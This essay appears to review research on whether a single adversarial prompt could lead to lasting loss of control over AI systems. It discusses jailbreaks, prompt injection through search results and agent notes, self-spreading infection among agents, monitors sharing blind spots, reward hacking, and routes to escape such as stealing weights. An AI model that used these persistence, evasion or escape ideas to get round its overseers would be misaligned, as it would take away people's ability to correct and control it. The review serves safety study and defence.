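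In these conversations, the user's messages did much to pull the model back, but an AI system working alone might get none. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also reports a suggestion that a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. That character could be bad, but an attacker would not necessarily have chosen it.

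None of these experiments shows a model persistently pursuing a harmful goal. To show that, researchers would have to change a model's behaviour with a prompt, stop directing it, give it other tasks and some obstacles, and find that it still pursued the same goal. The models in Lu and colleagues' study were also much less capable than the best models of their time and did not use extended reasoning, so newer systems could behave differently.

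### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that training a model to behave well may make it easier to subvert. To avoid bad behaviour, a model needs an internal distinction between good and bad. The more cleanly training separates this distinction from the rest of the model, the easier it may be for an attacker to reverse it without changing anything else. Their opinion article sketches three kinds of attack but reports no new experiments.

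One kind of attack changes the model's internal activity directly, by adding a fixed quantity that shifts its answers, for example from neutral to favourable towards Vladimir Putin. This requires access to the model's internals. Another kind edits the model's output without changing the model. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence so that it justified the invasion of Ukraine, but it did rewrite a biased sentence to make it neutral. An attacker could collect many such pairs and train a separate model to turn neutral sentences into biased ones. The original model behaves well throughout, so this is hardly a case of it becoming misaligned.

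Only the attack through the input involves an adversarial prompt, and for it West and Aydin rely on work by Wolf and colleagues. Under a theorem from that work, an attacker needs at most about ln(1/α)/β sentences, where α is the initial weight of the model's ill-behaved component and β measures how strongly each sentence of bad text points to that component. Better training lengthens the attack by lowering α, but if it also sharpens the distinction between good and bad text, it raises β, which shortens the attack. If training reduces α from one in a billion to one in a billion billion and raises β from 1 to 2, the two effects cancel, and about 21 sentences are still enough. Better training makes the attack easier, as the paradox requires, only if β grows by a larger factor than ln(1/α), and West and Aydin do not estimate either quantity.

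Lu and colleagues partly tested whether an attacker can simply reverse a model's character. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the assistant character made harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks much rarer. Pushing it the other way made them only slightly more common, and a strong enough push degraded the writing. Some models became mystical and theatrical rather than wicked. These results suggest that the opposite of a well-behaved assistant need not be an equally competent villain, but they are not decisive, because the researchers varied how close the models were to the assistant character, not how good they were. The paradox is plausible for attackers who can alter a model's internals, but the argument that it makes prompts more dangerous is still largely theoretical.

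### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

A subverted model is less dangerous if the attack also makes it less competent. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax. They measure it as

(baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

where the baseline comes from the model without the added refusals, and jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions the model actually answers. If accuracy falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the tax is 50 per cent.

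It is hard to tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse biology or mathematics, then applied eight types of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they triggered the model's existing refusals by rewording school arithmetic to be about bombs and other alarming things. To check that odd wording alone was not causing mistakes, they also wrote a version about unicorns and similar subjects, and kept only the questions whose harmless version the model could answer.

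Jailbreaks that were about equally good at preventing refusals differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Methods that use another language model to rewrite the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little.

This is less reassuring for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7 per cent. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that hide the question in a cipher,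 which weaker models often failed to decode.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current safety classifiers, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated method, got past them on 92 to 100 per cent of a small set of harmful biology prompts. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe.

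Jailbroken models may lose more ability on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by about 40 per cent on an agentic biology task. This matters for the loss-of-control route, which requires a model to act competently over many steps. But the models in these studies lost ability because they had to process elaborate prompts alongside their tasks. Drift during an ordinary conversation involves no such prompts, and neither study measured how much ability a model loses through it.

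## How one failure could lead to permanent loss of control

Some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system must never fail badly, even once, though they were not writing mainly about jailbreaks. "Once" can mean a single decision or the first use of a dangerously capable system. Whether an adversarial prompt could cause the fatal failure depends a good deal on which is meant.

### Failures that come too late to learn from

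Machine-learning systems usually improve by making mistakes and being corrected. This does not work for what Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, calls a catastrophe, an event so bad that people are "not willing to let it happen even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The definition depends on what people will tolerate, so a catastrophe in this sense need not threaten extinction.

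In his formal model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, developers can show any transcript, even an invented one, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask the judge, and one catastrophic transcript means immediate failure. Christiano therefore describes a training method by two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there isn't one, so good average performance can't hide the risk of catastrophe.

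A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to observations that people could fairly expect it to handle. Adversarial prompts seem to qualify as such observations, because attackers send strange inputs to public chatbots all the time and developers can hardly claim to be surprised by them.

In principle, developers could run the agent in every possible environment before each episode, add any catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found no more. But they could never test every environment. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹ different 30-token prompts. Christiano suggested replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, another AI system that learns to provoke catastrophes. Developers would deploy the agent only after the adversary had failed a set number of times in a row. He warned that this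 approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

In 2018 he illustrated one of these problems by supposing it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the *N*th way a system can fail. At that rate, searching a thousand times as long finds only about ten more failures, and the world, which is far more complicated than any training process, will expose others. He considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might be impossible. He was more hopeful about ruling out only "malign" failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, than about ruling out incompetence as well.

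*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) objects that catastrophes are inevitable in complex systems as conditions drift, so a standard that forbids all of them would rule out every technology, with or without AI. This is a good objection to judging a system by outcomes alone, but it is weaker against Christiano's version of the standard, which requires only that the agent not make a terrible decision on inputs it should be able to handle.

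### Inputs a system could meet and inputs it will meet

Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if problems with its objectives would never make it misbehave, whatever physically possible input it received, and "practically aligned" if they never make it misbehave on the inputs it will in fact receive. By inputs he means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a text prompt. He excludes direct changes to a model's parameters, arguing by analogy that a soldier's loyalty need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery.

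Practical alignment is what ultimately matters, because an input does no harm if the model never receives it. Suppose a trillion of the 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token prompts would subvert a model. A random prompt would have a 10⁻¹²⁹ chance of being one of them, so without an adversary the developer could ignore them. But an attacker searches for a prompt that works and sends it to the model. The better attackers are at searching, the closer practical alignment comes to requiring full alignment.

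Carlsmith doesn't make this argument himself. He uses "adversarial dynamics" to mean an AI system deceiving the people who test it, not attacks by outsiders. His distinction also limits the argument, because the misbehaviour that concerns him most is power-seeking. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to one town and not another during certain storms. That could do a lot of damage, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future unless the system also tries to gain power or to stop people from taking the grid away from it.

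So a prompt that produces insults, or even a weapon recipe, is not the sort of input that would lead to loss of control. Most attackers would have little reason to look for one that does, because they want an answer or some money, and an AI system that nobody can control is no use to them. Exceptions would include groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one (Nielsen, 2025, *ASI existential risk*). An attacker with an ordinary aim might also set off something worse by accident, although none of the experiments on changes of character found a model that kept pursuing a harmful goal.

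Safety standards should be stricter when the stakes are higher. Carlsmith notes that the damage from a bridge failure or plane crash is contained and passive, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread and become harder to stop. He thinks a facility storing a virus that could kill almost everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack, even though nobody builds bridges to that standard. He sees a capable power-seeking system as more like the virus, and calls it "an extremely dangerous game" to rely on such a system never meeting the wrong opportunity. If he is right about the stakes, a fault is unacceptable even if only a determined attacker could trigger it.

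### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates a system so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. People can learn from the failures of weaker systems but not from a failure on that try, and he thinks most of the danger comes from this.

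In his examples, a system is dangerous enough if it could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it could hack, or if it could design self-replicating molecular machines, order the ingredients by email, and pay or persuade someone to mix them. The second example relies on a technology that doesn't exist, and many people find it hard to take seriously. But the argument needs only the more general assumption that above some level of ability, a hostile system wins before anyone can react.

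Yudkowsky also expects success with weaker systems to be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. Developers can't train a system by letting it attempt lethal actions and correcting it, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only once the system is capable enough to defeat its operators, and others may return after an early fix. A developer who patched every known jailbreak in one model could not assume the patches would work in a much more capable successor.

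But his "try" covers the whole operation of a dangerous system, which might include billions of prompts. He would also accept a powerful system that could do some enormous engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that present methods can't achieve even this. *AGI Ruin* therefore supports the idea of a fatal prompt only if we also assume that developers have built a system above the threshold that behaves well in ordinary use but turns hostile on some input an attacker can find. Yudkowsky would probably consider that scenario optimistic, because he expects the system to be hostile even without an adversarial prompt.

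In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed. He rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Jailbreaks seem to us a good example of failures that people can learn from, because they are common and mostly harmless, and researchers can repeat them at will. But researchers can't use them to test how a system behaves when it has a real chance to take over.

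### An attempt to train out every failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to meet the never-once standard on a harmless task. Christiano had proposed the project. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add one more without injuring any characters. A language model proposed sentences, and a separate classifier rejected any it flagged as possibly containing an injury. The researchers counted any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

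The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary excerpts from fan fiction, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3, an earlier language model, produced more by paraphrasing these descriptions. For the third, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively.

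They also made the classifier so cautious that it rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being injurious. As a result, it rejected around a quarter of harmless excerpts too. This had little downside on such an easy task, because the language model could try again, and human raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test on 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. Two failures in 100,000 is very good by most standards, but at that rate a system would fail about 2,000 times in 100 million excerpts.

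The team later decided that it had presented the results too favourably. It had aimed for a system with no failures that anyone could find, and had fallen well short. After publication, one member used the tool for about 40 minutes and wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier scored the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to let the sentence through. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant injuries disguised in this way. The researchers suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable in general.

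The researchers also concluded that they had chosen the wrong sort of task. The classifier was small and often failed because it didn't understand that someone had been hurt. The catastrophes that worried the team require skill, such as hacking the data centre that runs the AI system and feeding its operators false information. A model capable of this is also capable of not doing it, which made the researchers more hopeful that training could prevent it. This is close to Christiano's distinction between malign failures and incompetence, and it makes the experiment weaker evidence about loss of control than its title suggests.

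Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, and later seems to have dropped most of this work. Some of its approach has lasted. Developers in 2026 also put separate safety classifiers around their models, and testers still report how long it takes to break them. OpenAI has searched far more than Redwood could, but even it doesn't claim to have removed every universal jailbreak.

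### One bad answer

If adversarial prompts can't be relied on to fail, the risk depends on how much else has to go wrong after one succeeds. The smallest possible failure is a single answer. That answer doesn't change the model, so for the model itself to escape control, the answer has to start a process that continues after the conversation ends, such as a computer running a program the model wrote.

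Yudkowsky writes that for a system much more intelligent than people, "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" is probably enough to escape. If so, such a system could escape within a single conversation, through one answer that manipulates the reader. But he asserts this about much smarter systems in general without showing it for any particular one, and a system with that ability would be dangerous in every conversation where it had a bad aim. For any less capable system, all of the difficult steps come after the bad answer.

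### One subverted copy

A model working as an agent has more opportunity to do harm. Developers run many copies of a model at once, each with its own conversation and tools, and an adversarial prompt might subvert one in the middle of a long task. That copy would have to stay subverted long enough to matter. Lu and colleagues found that a few ordinary questions can return a jailbroken assistant to its usual character, though they tested a much weaker model.

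The copy would also have to keep succeeding. Suppose that taking power requires 1,000 separate steps and that the copy has a 99 per cent chance of completing each one without a serious mistake or being caught. If the steps are independent, it completes all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. The calculation is crude, since a good agent can recover from mistakes and one mistake may expose the whole plan. But it shows that small improvements in reliability can make a hopeless plan plausible, so the failures of clumsy agents are only limited evidence that better ones would fail.

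The damage a subverted AI system could do depends on its access as much as its skill. Carlsmith lists ways to control a system's options, such as keeping it on a computer without an internet connection, and its incentives, such as making it likely that bad behaviour will be caught. He compares this with hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. These precautions don't require knowing which prompt might subvert the system, but they weaken if the system is much better at hacking than the people who set them up.

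A subverted copy could affect later sessions through what it writes down. Many agents keep notes or other files so that they can continue a task later. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, the agent reads it again at the start of the next session. On a related point, Carlsmith says that people may want systems that remember earlier events, although this makes it harder to predict what those systems will become able to do.

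This kind of persistence is fairly fragile, because the model is unchanged and someone who finds the contaminated note can delete it. The copy would be much harder to remove if it could run where its developer couldn't shut it down. It would need enough computing power and the model's parameters, which it would have to steal if the model were closed. With an open-weight model, anyone can already run a copy that the developer can't switch off, but that copy would still have only the equipment that its operator gave it or that it managed to take.

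### Many copies at once

An attacker can reach many copies by sending each the same prompt, or by putting it on a web page that many agents read. The prompt might also spread by itself, if a subverted agent includes it in a message to another agent, which then does the same.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated this with up to one million agents that talked in random pairs. All of them ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model that accepts pictures. The researchers placed one specially altered image in the memory of a randomly chosen agent. Agents passed the image on during conversations and stored it in their own memories, and almost all of them eventually produced harmful output without further action by the attacker.

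This is a good demonstration that a single adversarial input can spread very far. But the researchers designed the simulation to allow spreading, with identical agents, constant contact between strangers, and nobody looking for the image and removing it. The agents were also far too weak to take power, and making them produce harmful text falls far short of making them cooperate on a plan.

Whether such an outbreak grows depends on how many other agents each subverted agent subverts, on average, before someone or something stops it. If the number is two, one subverted agent leads to more than a million new ones in the twentieth generation. If it is one half, the outbreak dies out after affecting an average of two agents, including the original one. A defence can therefore miss some transmissions as long as it keeps the average below one, for instance by clearing memories often or by preventing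 agents from passing on material they don't need to share. Gu and colleagues derived a similar condition for their simulation but left open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

Even an outbreak that reached every copy would not make the harm permanent if the developer could switch off the servers and restore clean memories. To do this, people would have to notice the outbreak in time and be willing to act. They might hesitate if hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same model. Carlsmith lists several ways an AI system could gain power, including making people more reliant on it. He also thinks that many separate failures could add up to a catastrophe without the systems coordinating. It is harder to see how uncoordinated failures would keep people from recovering afterwards.

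### Whether the other copies would help

If an attack subverts one copy in a million, the remaining copies have the same abilities as the subverted one and almost a million times its computing power. They could look for it, repair software and warn people. Carlsmith expects that AI systems that behave well in practice might help supervise others, and Nielsen considers a broader version of this the best sceptical reply to his own scenario of an engineered virus. People have usually dealt with new technologies by responding to problems as they arose, and they would have very capable AI systems to help.

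Nielsen accepts that this will work well in the short term, but he is less sure about sudden advances, which can leave institutions behind. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that nothing guarantees defence will be as easy as attack. If one copy could quickly release something that a million copies could not contain, their greater numbers would not help. But that depends on the particular attack, and in a slow contest over computers, money and influence, the numbers should matter a great deal.

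A more direct problem is that the copies have the same parameters, so a prompt that subverts one is likely to subvert another in a similar situation. A copy assigned to investigate the attack may have to read the text that caused it. Suppose three guards each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one attack in a million. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss one in a hundred, and an attacker who knows the blind spot can make them miss nearly every time.

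Using guards from different developers helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. Many of FAR.AI's ready-made attacks worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not on the two better-defended models. Even identical copies of a model don't always fail together, because each copy's response also depends on the rest of its input. Labeling text as untrusted evidence stopped two attacks in Liu and colleagues' tests, and a guard can treat everything it reads that way. An attacker would then need a prompt that works on both the guard and the agent it guards, and would need to find it before the developer learned of the first attack.

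## Whether more capable models become robust

One reply to the loss-of-control worry is that a system able to overpower humanity would be too clever to be tricked by a prompt. On this view, today's models are easy to fool because they still misunderstand a great deal, and by the time a model is dangerous enough for a single failure to matter, nobody will be able to make it fail. This argument holds only if models become robust at least as early as they gain dangerous abilities.

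In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the organisation behind the 2026 leaderboard, disputed AI safety researchers' common assumption that robustness would improve by itself as systems became more capable. As far as he knew, no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attacker.

But he worried mainly that during training, a main system, which acts in the world, would exploit the weaker helper systems that developers use to train and check it, and end up misaligned. He did not expect AI systems to cause catastrophic harm as a direct result of someone exploiting them. An aligned main system that attackers can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous, he wrote, especially if it could improve itself and repair the weakness.

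*The Case for Robustness* (2024) argues that an advanced system's good values might not matter if it has enough influence and people can make it misbehave. Self-repair helps only if the system finds the weakness before an attacker does, which is harder if the attacker has AI of similar ability. Gleave had a related but secondary concern that an aligned but exploitable system might be unable to restrain misaligned ones.

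### How training finds a helper's mistakes

The simplest helper is a reward model, a scoring function that developers train to predict people's judgements. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This improves the answers when the scores are right, but it reinforces a bad answer just as strongly if the reward model scores it highly, because training uses only the score. Training therefore favours answers that exploit the reward model's errors, even if the main system has no aim of deceiving anyone.

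Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 sensibly but gives the remaining one, which is gibberish, a higher score than any good answer. A randomly chosen answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being gibberish, but if developers generate 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance rises to about 10 per cent. With 5,000 answers, it is over 99 per cent. Gleave notes that reward models for language do give some meaningless text high scores.

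*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with √*K* and then declined as training against an imperfect reward model continued. *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. Developers commonly limit this decline by training the model to maximise *R* − λ*K*, where *R* is the reward model's score and λ sets the penalty for moving away. A large λ limits both how much the model can exploit the reward model's errors and how much it can improve.

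A bigger reward model isn't necessarily harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three sizes of a strong reward model, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences into a text worked more often as size increased, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

This failure lasts longer than a jailbreak because training builds the exploited errors into the main system's parameters, so every copy has them from the first message. But the adversarial input is the main system's output, and no malicious user is involved. Gleave's argument is a good reason to care about robustness in general, but it gives little support to the idea that a user's prompt could be devastating.

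Some errors are also harmless. In one of Gleave's examples, a self-driving car gets 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. The stickers would make the car circle forever, which is annoying, but the car would still avoid crashing.

The essay subjectively rates several alignment methods by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

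| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: a model that imitates people answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and developers train a new model on the results | High | Low | Medium |
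| Auditing tools: tests and inspections of the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two methods do worst because the main system learns to maximise a signal that the helper supplies. A system trained by imitation gains little from fooling anyone, but its performance stops at around the human level. In amplification, the copies share the same weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread through a chain of questions. An audit doesn't directly reward any behaviour, but if an expensive model fails one, the laboratory will probably adjust the training and test again rather than discard the model. Each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

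Gleave preferred methods that still work when some helpers fail. Developers could use several unrelated checks and keep the main system from querying any that it doesn't need for training. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current helper. Training could then still work if an attack fooled the helper once, as long as the same attack didn't keep working.

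### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The clearest evidence that a highly skilled AI can still lack robustness comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing against itself, an opponent trying to win.

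The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. The first version tricked KataGo into ending the game too early by passing, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule added, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far the program searches ahead. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

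The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Yet the adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

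KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then won almost no games. After the researchers trained it further, using about half as much computing power again, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More training on known attacks.** A new ring attack won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Against a slightly earlier version, an adversary found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
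- **Nine rounds of attack and retraining.** The final program beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The last adversary in the series used 26 per cent and won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 visits.
- **A different type of neural network.** An adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

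The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. But a program that had learned to deal with one version of the ring attack often lost to the next, even though people see the later versions as minor variations that are no harder to handle. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, so a more efficient way to generate varied attacks might make this defence much stronger.

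Go is still a narrow domain. KataGo can't read a warning about rings or consider why its opponent is playing strangely, but a system able to overpower humanity presumably could. The experiments show that superhuman performance doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't rule out that broad understanding would produce it. Gleave's counterexample is that people have general intelligence, yet some still lose their possessions, and sometimes their lives, to cults.

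### Larger models and longer reasoning

Language models are more general, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI study that Gleave co-wrote, tested attacks on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam, and the attacks added a few tokens to change the answer. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

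Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20. But at every model size tested, doubling the computing power used for this training less than doubled the computing power an attacker needed to keep the same success rate, so the attacker would gain if both sides kept doubling. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think attacking could eventually require more computing power than defending if the trend continues. None of the trained models reliably resisted the attack when it came at the start of the prompt instead of the end.

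*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the view that capable systems are hard to fool. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used methods that resemble human persuasion, such as role-play and emotional appeals, and could revise their prompts after each failure. The researchers then compared the attackers' and targets' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When the target scored higher than the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell rapidly. The researchers forecast that human testers using such methods will become less and less effective.

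But stronger models were also better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their test scores. An attacker with access to a recent model can therefore close much of the gap. Training also affected robustness independently of capability, since four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted.

The Go adversary was far less skilled than KataGo by any ordinary measure, but it had trained against KataGo specifically. An attacker who can search at length for a target's particular weaknesses may not need to be generally smarter than the target. Panfilov and colleagues did not test automated searches of that kind.

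A model can also become more robust by reasoning for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two OpenAI models without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases, with important exceptions, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more computing power on reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, replied that this result assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so it is a poor substitute for robust training.

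### Gleave's forecasts of 2023

Gleave's essay gives rough probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness: 20 per cent before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform the world economy), 45 per cent after it, and 35 per cent never. The essay counts the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This bar is deliberately low, so a model with many known jailbreaks could meet it if none of them led to anything terrible.

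Adversarial robustness might be solved before transformative AI arrives, through a sudden insight or gradual progress alongside capabilities. Gleave considered this the best case, particularly if the solution came well in advance. If it came only just before, developers would still have vulnerable AI helpers for a while, but people could check more of the helpers' work themselves.

He thought a solution was more likely after transformative AI, because much more money would be at stake and AI could do some of the research. His precedent was cryptography, where codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades until designers produced some that have withstood every practical attack. The danger would come before the solution. Developers could protect a vulnerable system from outsiders by restricting access to it or keeping it off the internet, but they could not isolate it from the helpers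 that train it.

If nobody ever solves adversarial robustness, attackers could trick even a well-meaning and very capable system into acting against people's interests. Governments might attack each other's systems and deter attacks by threatening retaliation, as they do with nuclear weapons, but this would be less stable because it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack. AI systems might instead agree not to exploit one another, or one might gain a large enough lead to defend itself against the rest. The main system's own vulnerability would then be a serious problem, though mostly through conflict between powerful actors.

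The forecasts are personal judgements from the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Gleave's 2024 Go paper later warned that if researchers can't achieve robustness in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings, but his later study with Howe suggests that defenders may have an advantage in the long run. Neither paper gives a probability for these outcomes.

### Where the better results of 2026 come from

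In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted adversarial prompts far better than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four were leading models, so general capability is unlikely to explain the large difference. But FAR.AI tested each model together with the safeguards its developer runs outside the model, so the results don't show how much of the resistance came from the model itself.

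OpenAI has published more direct evidence about prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained at about the same scale as the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making other models fail, for instance by hiding text in a search result that made an agent send out private data. It trained the defending models at the same time and rewarded them for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so refusing everything would not have earned the reward. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

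The researchers gave GPT-Red scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition that differed from its training tasks. Fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. These tests excluded safeguards outside the model, so the low rate reflects the model's own behaviour. In other tests, which used attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50 to 89 per cent of the time.

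Each new GPT model was also more capable than the last, so the trend alone doesn't show whether capability or training made the models more robust. A smaller experiment separates the two better, because a single defending model trained against an improving attacker. Its robustness rose almost steadily, and it ended up more robust than models trained against attackers that did not improve. Capability still helped indirectly, because GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and a better starting model can become a better attacker. People who want to break these models can also benefit from better starting models.

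The Go program that had trained through nine rounds also beat its earlier opponents but then lost to new ones, which is a reason for caution about these results. Many of the test attacks came from GPT-Red, which also helped train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved". AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in the same month, though for harmful cyber requests rather than prompt injection.

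Newer models can also be easier to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that an automated attack that tries many branching variations of a prompt succeeded 8.75 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, up from 5.02 per cent against Fable 5. Much of the increase came from the newer model refusing less often. Among the prompts that each model answered, the rates were closer, at 12.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 9.7 per cent for Fable 5. For attacks based on persuasion, the gap remained even among answered prompts, and Fable 5.1 really was less robust to them, according to the study.

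The strongest results of 2026 therefore seem to come more from developers' deliberate work than from capability alone, although nobody has measured how much is due to training and how much to safeguards outside the model. A developer that did less of this work could release an equally capable model that is much easier to subvert.

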